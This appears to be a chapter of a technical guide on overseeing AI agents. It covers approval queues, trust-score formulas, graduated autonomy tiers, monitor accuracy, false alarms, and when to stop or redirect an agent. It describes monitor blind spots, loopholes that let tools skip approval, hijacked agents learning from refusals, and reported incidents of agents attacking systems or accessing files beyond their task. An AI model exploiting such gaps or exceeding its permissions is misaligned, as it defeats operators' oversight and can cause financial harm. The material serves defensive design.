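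Many companies already require a second person to approve large payments. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch about 25%. But they may miss the same ones, especially if both read the same summary or each relies on the other to check. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a second check adds. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. A second reviewer is more likely to help if the two use different evidence, for example if one phones the supplier while the other checks the invoice.

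The automated check's 89% catch rate is a good reason to use it to screen routine commands, though the figure comes from the company that sells the product. How flagged actions are handled also matters. The model in Yan's experiment flagged every action that went beyond the task, but people then approved 46% of them. Auto mode instead blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for a safer route. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a person should also review a €48,000 payment to a new account.

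If nobody answers a request, the runtime can refuse it on timeout, as LibreFang does by default. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) suggests a less strict way of failing closed. In its worked example about publishing product reviews, items wait in a queue for a person if the policy service is down. The invoice agent could likewise queue unanswered requests and carry on with other invoices. Neither approach has experimental support in these studies, but both are safer than treating an unanswered request as approved.

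The approval deadline should fit the task. An invoice due in two weeks can wait a full working day for approval, and the runtime can check the supplier's details again before paying. An agent that resubmits every expired request would fill the manager's queue, so the operator needs to limit resubmissions. In auto mode, Claude Code brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there to ask.

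## How a trust score changes and restricts an agent

Claude Code brings in a person after three blocked actions in a row. This rule works like a very simple trust score, because it counts recent trouble and restricts the agent when the count gets too high. A full trust score covers a longer history and can restrict the agent by degrees. An operator mainly needs to know how many anomalies make the agent lose access and how long the agent takes to regain it. Both depend on the formula that updates the score, and formulas that look alike can produce very different results.

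### AgentCap's formula

AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao that issues 30-second payment tokens, keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each agent. It updates the score after every outcome:

after a normal outcome: new score = *t* + *r* × (1 − *t*)

after an anomaly: new score = *t* × (1 − *d*)

*t* is the current score, *r* is the recovery rate and *d* is the decay rate. By default, the score starts at 0.8, with *r* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.3. A normal outcome therefore closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30% of the score. An anomaly can be a completed call that the operator's software labels as suspicious, or a request that AgentCap refuses.

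Suppose the invoice agent has three anomalies in a row:

1. The score falls from 0.8 to 0.560.
2. It falls to 0.392, and the agent loses write access. It can still read invoices, but it can't make payments or change records.
3. It falls to 0.274. AgentCap cancels all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

An isolated agent can't get a token for any tool, so the third step is an automatic emergency stop. Crossing a threshold also cancels tokens that AgentCap has already issued. The gateway checks for cancelled tokens before each call, so the agent can't keep using them.

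Individual tools can require a higher score. In the sample banking policy, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8, which is also the starting score. A new agent can therefore make payments immediately, but it loses that ability after a single anomaly.

### Earning the score back

After one anomaly the score is 0.56, which leaves a gap of 0.44 below 1. The gap has to shrink to 0.2 before the agent can pay again, and each normal outcome multiplies it by 0.99:

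0.44 × 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.2

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 79, so the agent needs 79 clean outcomes to make up for one anomaly. After two anomalies in a row, it needs 111. Even if a long clean record has raised an agent's score to just below 1, one anomaly lowers it to just below 0.7, and the agent then needs 41 clean outcomes before its next payment.

AgentCap bases the trust score on the number of outcomes, regardless of how much time passes. An invoice agent that makes 200 calls a day can therefore recover from one anomaly within half a day, while one that makes 10 calls a day needs about eight days. The formula also gives every normal outcome the same weight, so reading 79 invoices is enough to restore an agent's right to make payments. An operator who finds this too lenient could count only outcomes that involve a similar level of risk.

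Recovery can also fail because refusals count as anomalies. For example, if a false alarm lowers the invoice agent's score to 0.56 and the agent then tries to pay a genuine supplier, AgentCap refuses because the score is below 0.8. That refusal lowers the score to 0.392. If the agent tries again, AgentCap refuses again, the score falls to 0.274 and the agent is isolated.

A small mistake can start the same sequence. The sample policy requires the agent to have a valid permission to check the bank balance before it can request a payment. If the agent forgets this step, AgentCap refuses the payment and removes 30% of the score. Counting refusals makes sense when an agent is probing for gaps in the rules, which is the reason Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give. But an operator learns nothing new about the agent from a refusal caused only by a low score, so it would be better not to count those.

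An isolated agent can't recover through good behaviour, because without tokens it produces no normal outcomes. Someone has to lift the isolation.

### The effect of occasional anomalies

Most agents won't have three anomalies in a row, but they may have one every so often. Suppose that a share *p* of outcomes are anomalies, scattered at random. The average score settles where the expected gain from normal outcomes equals the expected loss from anomalies:

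(1 − *p*) × *r* × (1 − *t*) = *p* × *d* × *t*

Solving for *t* gives the long-run average:

*t* = *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *p*) + *pd*)

With the default settings, the average trust score is about 0.77 if 1% of outcomes are anomalies, 0.62 at 2% and 0.39 at 5%. This calculation ignores isolation. At a 5% anomaly rate, a real agent would eventually have several anomalies close together and lose all its access.

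The average trust score stays at 0.8 or above only if fewer than about 1 outcome in 121 is an anomaly. Even at a 1% anomaly rate, the sample payment rule would block payments at least a third of the time. This is because the agent always needs at least 41 clean outcomes after an anomaly before it can make payments again, and the chance that the last 41 were all clean is 66%.

The formula does not distinguish false alarms from real misbehaviour. If the monitoring rules wrongly flag 5% of a well-behaved agent's calls, its score falls as far as that of an agent that misbehaves in 5% of its calls. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary work before choosing the thresholds. How well a score separates safe agents from dangerous ones depends on the monitoring.

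### The 23 settings

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested how the settings affect isolation, changing one at a time. Repeated anomalies led to isolation in every case:

| Setting changed | Values tested | Anomalies before isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | From 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 | 10 at 0.1, 5 at 0.2, 3 at 0.3, 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 at 0.7 |
| Recovery rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 each time |
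| Threshold for losing sensitive permissions | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 each time |
| Threshold for isolation | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

The decay rate matters most. At a rate of 0.1, an agent can keep some access after nine anomalies in a row, even if each one is a payment to a fraudster. At 0.7, a single false alarm is enough to isolate the agent.

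The test shows less than its 23 settings suggest. The default appears in all five rows, so there are only 19 different combinations. Eight of the 23 couldn't have changed the result, because the recovery rate has no effect during an unbroken run of anomalies and the first threshold has no effect on isolation. The remaining numbers follow from a formula that anyone can work out without running an agent:

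anomalies before isolation = ln(isolation threshold ÷ starting score) ÷ ln(1 − *d*), rounded up

The test confirms that the software applies its formula correctly, but it doesn't show how often the monitoring rules would flag anomalies in real work.

Each trial also included one legitimate request, and AgentCap allowed all of them. This is weak evidence that the score rarely blocks legitimate requests. In one trial the agent started at 0.6, a score at which the sample payment rule would have refused it, so the request in that trial must have required less trust. The test also didn't include false alarms followed by a normal day's work, the situation in which the defaults look harshest.

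### The score and the attack results

AgentCap sharply reduced successful attacks in its main tests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, it cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for an agent running GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero for one running the newer GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second set of attacks, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4.

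These results don't show that the trust score stopped any attacks. AgentCap issues a token only if a request meets seven conditions, and most of them don't involve the score. One checks where sensitive details came from, so if an account number appears only in an untrusted document, AgentCap refuses the payment on the first attempt, even if the agent has a perfect score. Others require certain steps to come first or forbid risky combinations of permissions.

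Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran five smaller experiments to isolate parts of the system, including the limits on delegation and the forbidden combinations, but none isolated the trust score. To measure its contribution, they would have to repeat the attacks with the score switched off. The score could matter more in long attacks, where an agent tries one thing after another, but that also needs testing.

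When there was no attack, agents' task completion rate was between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points lower with the whole AgentCap system than without it. Some of this loss may come from the trust score, since a refused request also lowers the score, but the published figures don't separate the causes.

### Revka's tracker

Revka, an agent runtime based on ZeroClaw's code, uses a much more forgiving formula. According to the source code of version 2026.6.12, its trust tracker keeps a separate score for each domain, which is typically a single tool. Each score starts at 0.8. A success adds 0.01, up to a maximum of 1, and a correction subtracts 0.05, down to a minimum of 0. A correction can be a person's refusal to approve a call, a quality failure or a departure from a standard procedure.

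Seven corrections in a row reduce a score from 0.8 to 0.45. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the tracker lowers the agent's autonomy for that tool by one level.

Five successes offset one correction, so the score tends to rise as long as fewer than one event in six is a correction. An agent that needs correcting 5% of the time would keep a score close to 1. In AgentCap, the same share of anomalies would move an agent's score towards 0.39, and the agent would probably end up in isolation.

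| | AgentCap | Revka |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one bad event, starting at 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Good events needed to return to 0.8 | 79 | 5 |
| Bad events in a row before the first general restriction | 2 | 7 |
| Usual score if 5% of events are bad | 0.39, ignoring isolation | Close to 1 |
| Effect of doing nothing for a month | None | Moves halfway back to 0.8 |

Revka's score is especially lenient if the manager doesn't read approval requests carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, less than one in six. If a manager refused dangerous requests at that rate, and Revka recorded each approved one as a success, the score would tend to rise even if every request were dangerous.

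The other unusual feature is that the score drifts back to 0.8 over time, with a half-life of 30 days:

new score = 0.8 + (old score − 0.8) × 0.5^(days ÷ 30)

An idle agent's score rises from 0.45 to above 0.5 in just under a week, and would take only about six weeks to get there from zero. This change over time keeps an old mistake from restricting an agent forever, and also reduces the benefit of an old good record. But a week of inactivity doesn't fix a faulty prompt, so the agent's score should recover only after the prompt is fixed.

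The tracker doesn't apply this drift when it reads a score. Another part of the program has to trigger it, and each new success or correction restarts the drift's timer. If the program triggers the drift only once a day, a busy agent's score will barely drift.

A restart may matter more, because the tracker holds its scores in memory. It can export them, but its code has no function for loading them back, so a restarted agent begins again at 0.8 unless Revka handles this elsewhere. Like an emergency stop, a trust score needs a saved file to survive a restart.

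If each tool has its own score, the invoice agent can still make payments when its browser keeps failing. But if a forged invoice hijacks the agent and a manager refuses several of its payments, the agent keeps full access to email and files. AgentCap's single score would restrict the hijacked agent's email and files too, but it also restricts every tool when only one is causing trouble.

### Whether Revka acts on the score

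A runtime can calculate a trust score without using it, much as ZeroClaw's list of protected actions apparently had no effect. Revka's approval code uses the score only if another part of the program has attached the tracker. By default the approval code starts without one, and every tool keeps the autonomy level from the settings, however often people refuse its requests.

An operator can check whether the trust tracker is active with a short test in supervised mode, where most calls need approval. The operator refuses the same file-writing request seven times, then chooses "Always" on the eighth, which normally allows that tool for the rest of the session. If the next call still prompts for approval, the tracker is active, because the low score overrides "Always". If the call goes through without a prompt, Revka isn't using the score. The test works only if the settings don't already require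 approval every time the tool is used.

One of Revka's own tests records a serious bug. After a person refused a tool seven times in supervised mode, the tool's level dropped to "read-only". The approval code skipped approval for read-only tools because the developers assumed another component would block them. But that component checked only the agent's general level, which was still "supervised", so the tool ran without approval. The developers have since fixed the bug by requiring approval in this case.

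When people use Revka through a chat app, a low trust score seems not to restrict some tools if the agent normally has full autonomy. Nobody is available to answer a prompt in that mode, so Revka refuses calls that need approval, except calls to the shell, which has its own list of permitted commands, and to tools from MCP servers that an administrator has set up. For an agent with full autonomy, a low score moves the tool to supervised, and the exception still lets the call through. For an agent that was already supervised, a low score moves the tool to read-only. Revka checks for read-only before it applies the exception, so it refuses the call. An operator can close this gap by listing the payment tool among those that always need approval.

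Revka has a second trust score that doesn't restrict anything. It is an average of past results, with 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0 for a failure. A supervising agent uses it to choose which agent should do a task. The average changes slowly once the record is long. If an agent has succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tasks, ten failures in a row lower its score only from 0.950 to 0.941. This may be fast enough for assigning work, but it's too slow for containing an agent that has just started to misbehave.

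### Restrictions by degree

A low score can restrict an agent without switching it off. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design with four tiers, based on a score from 0 to 100. The last column applies the tiers to the invoice agent.

| Tier | Score | What AWS permits | What the invoice agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Reading and listing only | Read invoices and supplier records |
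| Supervised | 41–70 | Writing, with a person's approval for high-risk actions | Update the ledger and propose payments |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Executing and modifying, with anomalies flagged for review | Make payments, with a later look at odd ones |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards | Pay €48,000 to a new account without asking |

Under AWS's rule, every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in testing, so deleting a restricted agent and creating a new one gains nothing. AgentCap starts new agents at a trust score of 0.8, which means that replacing a restricted agent could restore its access.

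AWS promotes agents slowly and demotes them quickly. To move up, an agent has to stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for a window of 50 actions. For example, it has to hold a score of at least 76 to enter the trusted tier, but it loses that status at the tier's lower boundary of 71. The gap prevents an agent near a boundary from repeatedly switching between two sets of permissions.

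The score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Safety has a weight of 20%, so an agent with zero for safety and perfect marks for everything else would score 80 and count as trusted. AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety. An agent moves down immediately if it falls below that minimum or if a prompt injection is detected. Immediate demotion is necessary because the score averages 50 actions, so a single action can change it by at most two points if all count equally.

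The gateway sits outside the agent and enforces the tiers. It also leaves forbidden tools off the agent's list, so the model is less likely to request them. When one agent passes work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. Without that rule, a restricted invoice agent could ask a trusted purchasing agent to make the payment. The design is sensible, but AWS doesn't report any tests of it.

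The top tier is hard to justify for payments because a forged invoice can hijack an agent with a perfect record as easily as one with a poor record. A low score should make the invoice agent's rules stricter, but a €48,000 payment to a new account should still need approval, however high the score.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, describe a way to restrict an agent's access without cutting it off entirely. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request, even those from inside the company's own network. In their example, a payment agent starts searching a directory for agents that build profiles of users, and triggers a few minor alerts by trying to reach internal systems unrelated to payments. Its trust score falls, and the system marks it "ReducedTrust" in a shared record.

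When the agent next requests a large payment, the payment service's gateway finds the mark. The agent's credentials are still valid, but the gateway now requires extra proof, such as evidence that the person in charge recently approved this type of payment. It can instead cap each transaction at a low amount. With such a cap, the invoice agent could still make €200 payments, but a €1,840 payment would have to wait for a manager.

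Because the record is shared, the restriction follows the agent to every service that checks the record. The score could draw on evidence such as completed tasks, policy violations and feedback from other agents. Huang and colleagues don't give a formula for combining this evidence, and they propose the framework without testing it experimentally.

### The risk of the request

A trust score describes the agent, but the risk also depends on what the agent asks to do. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, compare an agent that asks to send an email with one that asks to send financial projections to an outsider at an unusual hour. Both requests may need the same permission, but their risks are very different.

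One proposal adds a second score for each request, based on four factors: how sensitive the data is, whether the action can be reversed, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and whether it fits the assigned task. A high-risk request goes to a separate model, which compares it with the original task. If the request fits the task, the system might allow it and keep a detailed log; otherwise it refuses the request or asks a person. The checking model has to run outside the agent's context, because the text that hijacked the agent could otherwise mislead the checker too.

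Kurtz and Krawiecka present the factors and weights as provisional and call for tests before anyone relies on them. The basic idea is still useful for the invoice agent, which could keep reading invoices and drafting ledger entries with a low trust score because those requests carry little risk. It would need approval to change a supplier's account number, whatever its score.

### Challenges and containments

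Restrictions also differ in how they end. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which describes a design for access control at Google, distinguishes challenges from containments. A challenge requires more information before the system decides on a request. This might be a written reason, a touch on a physical security key or a manager's approval. A containment removes some or all of a user's or agent's access and is meant to last longer. Passing a challenge can lift some containments, but only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and the user's manager.

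In one example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports. It tries to open a highly confidential planning document on behalf of an employee who handles financial-services accounts in one region. The employee's risk score is already higher than usual because of other recent requests outside their assigned work. The document's policy requires a relevant work assignment, which the employee doesn't have, so the system requires the employee to confirm that they intended the agent's request and then get approval from the team that owns the document.

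If the employee fails the challenges, and a slower analysis of their recent activity also suggests a threat, the system contains both the employee and the agent, because the agent may not be the source of the problem. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of containment decisions and pass the rest to people. They describe a direction for the industry and give no error rates, so it isn't clear how often such a system would lock out an innocent employee.

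AgentCap's thresholds only contain an agent. After an anomaly, the agent loses access and regains it slowly, and AgentCap's formula has no step where someone can explain what happened. A challenge gives someone that chance and can settle a false alarm in minutes. For example, if the invoice agent pays an unfamiliar supplier, the finance manager can confirm that the supplier is genuine before the payment lowers the score.

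If the score has already fallen, the operator can remove the false alarm from the record and recalculate. Suppose an AgentCap agent had one false alarm at a score of 0.8, followed by 20 normal outcomes. Its score would then be 0.640, too low for payments under the sample rule. Without the false alarm, it would be 0.836, and the agent could pay the next supplier straight away. Correcting the score requires a complete log of outcomes and someone with the authority to change it.

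## How well scores and monitors detect misbehaviour

If the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments without an anomaly, AgentCap's formula raises its trust score from 0.8 to about 0.99999. An agent that sends 3 in every 1,000 payments to the wrong account still has about a 5% chance of a clean run that long, so the record can't establish a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. That rate is hundreds of times higher than the one in 100,000 that the score might suggest.

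Statisticians have a rule of thumb for clean records:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean actions

To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, an agent would need to make 30,000 payments without a failure. At any higher failure rate, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Making that many payments would take about four years at 20 a day, and the operator will probably have changed the model several times by then.

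### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of thumb assumes that future work will resemble past work. That assumption fails for fraud, because a convincing forged invoice may arrive only once in three years. If the agent has never received one, its record is no evidence of how it would handle one, and the first failure could cost €48,000.

Routine work can also hide how little risky work the agent has done. Suppose it reads 10,000 invoices a year and pays one new supplier a week, all without error. After a year it has more than 10,000 good outcomes, but only 52 are payments to new suppliers, and 52 clean payments are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.6%. An operator can count each kind of action separately, but the risky kinds will then take years to build up a useful record.

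A trust score is attached to an agent's identity rather than its software. Deleting a restricted agent and creating a new one therefore erases the bad record, which is why AWS starts every new agent on probation. If the operator installs a new model or rewrites the prompt, the agent keeps its name and score, even though the score is based on how the old version behaved. It would be safer to treat the agent as new after such a change.

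Copies of one agent also tend to fail together. A company might run fifty invoice agents with the same model and prompt, each with its own score, and a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the others. AgentCap's sample policy stops an agent's payments after a single anomaly. But if a fraudster sends a forged invoice for €1,840 to all fifty at once, each can pay it before being stopped, for a total of €92,000. A shared score could stop most of those payments if the first alarm came quickly enough, but one false alarm would then halt payments by all fifty agents.

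### Judging each action

Another approach, used by *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), is to judge each tool call separately, whatever the agent's record. Despite its name, the system doesn't score agents. It undoes common tricks for disguising a shell command, compares the call with 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review by a person. A call with a warning still goes ahead, and a call that matches no rule also goes ahead by default.

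The paper, from May, reports 96.7% correct verdicts on 630 test cases. Yang wrote these cases after freezing the rules, but whenever a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. The 96.7% therefore includes cases that the rules were patched to handle, and Yang doesn't claim that it shows how the system would do on new ones. In its comparison with other systems, the paper gives AgentTrust 95.4% on the same cases.

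In June, Yang (2026) published a second paper called *AgentTrust*, which tested the rules on 189 new actions. A second person, who wasn't an author, labelled these actions without seeing the original labels. The rules judged only 48.1% of the actions correctly and missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

The table combines results from the two papers. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, including a warning. A miss is a dangerous action that the system allows, with or without a warning.

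| Paper | What gave the verdict | Test cases | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Rules | 300 | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| May | Rules | 630 | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| May | Rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 630 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| June | Rules | 189 | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 189 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| June | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 189 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
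| June | GPT-5.5 | 189 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| June | DeepSeek | 189 | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

In the May tests, adding a language model as a second judge nearly eliminated misses but more than doubled false alarms. It also slows down checking, because a call to the model takes more than a second, while the rules need about two milliseconds per call.

Yang attributes the collapse in June to the many harmful actions that look exactly like harmless ones. The command `kubectl get secret` displays a password stored on a cloud system, and either a thief or an engineer fixing a fault may type it. The invoice agent has this problem too, because a payment to a fraudster contains the same fields as a payment to a supplier. Yang argues that no number of rules can separate such cases.

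The evidence on whether extra rules help when the verdict depends on intent is mixed. Yang's extra rules for cloud systems raised accuracy on the 189 actions from 48% to 56% but made no difference in three categories of this kind. However, the paper's results place two more categories in that group, and the extra rules raised accuracy in those by 12 and 13 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that rules written for one set of cases transfer poorly to another.

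The stronger models did much better, but the test was small. The published percentages fit a set with 58 harmless actions, so Sonnet 4.6's perfect result means no false alarms in 58 attempts. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. Yang's June paper also reports no outright blocks of harmless actions in a simulation of 45,000 actions, but the simulation replayed verdicts Yang had already measured on the test cases, so it adds little evidence. Neither paper tested live traffic.

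### Attacks that a monitor never catches

An average catch rate can hide attacks that a monitor always misses. Suppose a company tests its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor never catches 20 of them, catches eight every time, and catches the other 12 in only some trials. Its overall catch rate is between 23% and 47%.

The monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks ten times in a row. If all the attacks were equally easy to catch, it would have missed only about three that often, even at a 23% catch rate, so it has blind spots. Running it again won't catch those attacks, and an agent that finds a blind spot by chance could keep using it without setting off an alarm. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them.

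Monitors that check tool calls can also miss harm that doesn't involve one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks tool calls against rules verified by a proof-checking program. In 289 test attacks that succeeded despite the gate, it had allowed no call that changed anything. In 158 of those, it had allowed no calls at all, so the harm was presumably in the agent's written answer. Such a gate wouldn't stop an invoice agent from telling a clerk to pay a fraudster manually.

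AI companies publish figures for only part of their monitoring process. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how these companies check the agents they use for their own work. Other AI models read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones, and people then decide how to respond. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those flagged attacks are passed on by later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

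Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, its monitor flags 50% of the attacks in that work, later filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers act on 80% of what they receive. The company would respond to about 29% of attacks.

### One harmful call in 10,000

False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and one of them is harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones:

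chance that an alarm is real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Even if the monitor caught every harmful call, the chance that a flagged call is harmful would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that chance to about 8%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to about 47%. An operator comparing two monitors should therefore look at the false-alarm rate first, provided both catch a reasonable share of attacks.

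Alarms look more reliable on test sets than they would be where attacks are rare, because test sets contain so many attacks. Of the 630 cases in Yang's May paper, 344 are dangerous, 188 are harmless and the rest are in between. When the rules raise an alarm on a clearly dangerous or clearly harmless case, the alarm is right about 99% of the time. If the error rates stayed the same but only one call in 10,000 were harmful, an alarm would be right about 0.4% of the time.

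Misbehaviour can be far rarer in real searches. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. In a search that size, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% would flag about 48,000 harmless transcripts, which people or other software would have to sort through.

### What several alarms can show

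The agent's history can help here, even though it is a poor guarantee of good behaviour. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a forged invoice has hijacked the agent. If it has, the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the agent's calls, and otherwise on 1%. Each alarm is 90 times more likely from a hijacked agent than from a healthy one, so each multiplies the odds of a hijack by 90:

| Alarms in a row | Chance that the agent has been hijacked |
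|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 99% |

The best argument for a trust score, or for a simple rule that stops an agent after three alarms, is that several alarms are stronger evidence of misbehaviour than one. That depends on the false alarms being unrelated, and often they aren't. If a supplier starts using an unusual invoice format, the same monitoring rule may flag every invoice from that supplier, and the third alarm then adds almost no evidence to the first. An operator can count repeated alarms with the same cause as one.

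A trust score changes only after an event, so it works better against an agent that probes for gaps or sends many small payments than against one that makes a single transfer of €48,000.

The order of actions may matter more than their number. Yang's May system includes a tracker for seven suspicious sequences, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Each step can look harmless when the agent takes it. Switching the tracker off did not change any of the accuracy results, but the tests cleared the history between cases, so there was never a sequence to detect. Yang acknowledges this gap and plans to test the system on longer attacks.

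In the June paper, reusing the verdict from the most similar earlier action was right only about 58% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common verdict. The method kept matching harmless actions with harmful ones that had nearly the same text. Giving the earlier cases to a language model as background worked better, but only if two models had agreed on each verdict before the system stored it. Accuracy on the hardest cases then rose from 70% to 84%. Without that check, the model learned from its own mistakes and gained only two points.

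### When a stop is worth its cost

An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being real may still justify a stop if the possible harm is large enough. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the harm that a stop would avert. Stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, because the stop is wasted only if the alarm is false. Carrying on costs *p* × *L*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

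*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a stop would avert €100,000 of harm. If a needless stop costs €500, the threshold is about 0.5%, so the operator should stop the agent at every alarm. If a needless stop costs €2,000, the threshold is about 2%, and a single alarm isn't enough. Stopping at every alarm breaks even when a needless stop costs about €900.

Over 10,000 calls, stopping at every alarm would mean about 100 needless stops. These would cost €50,000 at €500 each, or €200,000 at €2,000 each, compared with €90,000 of harm averted on average. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would trigger about two false alarms every working day, and staff who have seen dozens of them may start to ignore new alarms, a risk the formula leaves out.

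The operator can also choose a cheaper response, such as holding one payment while a manager checks it, which might cost €10. If managers catch only 13.6% of bad payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, checking a bad payment averts an average loss of €13,600. The check is then worth its cost if the chance that the payment is bad exceeds about 0.07%, so even a weak alarm justifies it.

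All of this requires *p* to be a real probability, and scores usually aren't. To choose the score at which a product like Trust3 AI's automatically stops an agent, an operator would need to know how often agents with that score are misbehaving. The confidence figures in Yang's May system have the same limitation, because the system reports 0.95 whenever a call matches a risk pattern and also breaks a rule, however rare harmful calls are. An operator can use such numbers to rank alarms, but has to work out the probabilities from past alarms that someone has investigated.

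### How long discovery takes

*L* covers only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it shrinks while the problem goes unnoticed. If €90,000 of the €100,000 is already lost when the alarm sounds, *L* is €10,000. If each needless stop costs €500, the threshold rises to almost 5%, and the alarm that justified a stop earlier no longer does.

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI took days or weeks to identify misbehaviour by AI agents, and a faster stop command would not have shortened either delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In the other incident, an agent accessed Medicare files on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

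Monitoring after the fact can still limit later harm, for example if the operator cancels a stolen credential, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone out. GovAI recommends that companies publish how long they take to detect an attack and what share of their agents' work they monitor. An operator buying a monitor could ask the vendor for the same two figures.

Late discovery also means that people outside the company who need to know find out later. The Next Web notes that Europe's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, but the duty begins only when the company knows about one. A company may therefore have less to report if it monitors its agents badly.

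### Redirecting the agent

A monitor can also refuse one action and suggest a safer one, so that the agent can continue its task. The security company Check Point recommends this for most problems, according to ETN, a Finnish technology publication. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, Check Point wants software to stop it at once, because people can't react fast enough. But it thinks agents that are too determined to finish their task are much more common than hijacked ones. Such an agent might delete files or use a forbidden tool to get past an obstacle, and Check Point would rather steer it back to its task.

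In Check Point's experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions did. Agents offered the alternative also finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no security controls. ETN gives no figures and notes that the company ran the experiments in a research setting rather than on a commercial product. Check Point sells security software, so the result needs independent support.

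Two research papers tested defences that give the agent feedback. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracked where an agent's data came from and checked each action against a set of policies. When an action broke a policy, the agent received feedback specific to that situation. On AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks with attacks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that ending a run as soon as a monitor detected an attack made agents safer but noticeably reduced the number of legitimate tasks they finished. Giving the agent feedback improved both safety and task completion but added some delay.

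Strict blocking can prevent a lot of legitimate work as well as attacks. Across six kinds of work, *LEANGUARD* cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but the agents' success rate at legitimate tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In finance, travel and law, it fell to zero. In a separate test with a simulated shop, it fell only from 86.9% to 75.0%, so the loss seems to depend heavily on how well the rules fit the work.

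Redirecting an agent lowers *C* in the stopping formula. If a false alarm delays the invoice agent by only a few seconds while it looks up the supplier's account in the company's records, the operator can act on much weaker evidence. The agent must be able to follow the suggestion. "Use the account number in the supplier records" is useful for a known supplier but not for a new one, whose payment should go to a manager.

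Redirection is riskier if the agent has been hijacked, because each explanation of a refusal shows the agent what to avoid the next time it tries to carry out the attacker's instructions. An operator can rarely tell from one alarm whether an agent is hijacked or just overeager. The invoice agent's operator could therefore redirect it after the first alarm, hold all its payments after a second alarm with a different cause, and stop it after a third. If the monitor finds instructions to the agent in an invoice, the operator shouldn't wait for more alarms.

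## Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

An alarm about the invoice agent does little good if the people who receive it have no authority to act. The operator therefore has to decide in advance who can stop the agent and who can restart it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question for AI built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer could control the switch, though there are other candidates.

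### Seven possible triggers

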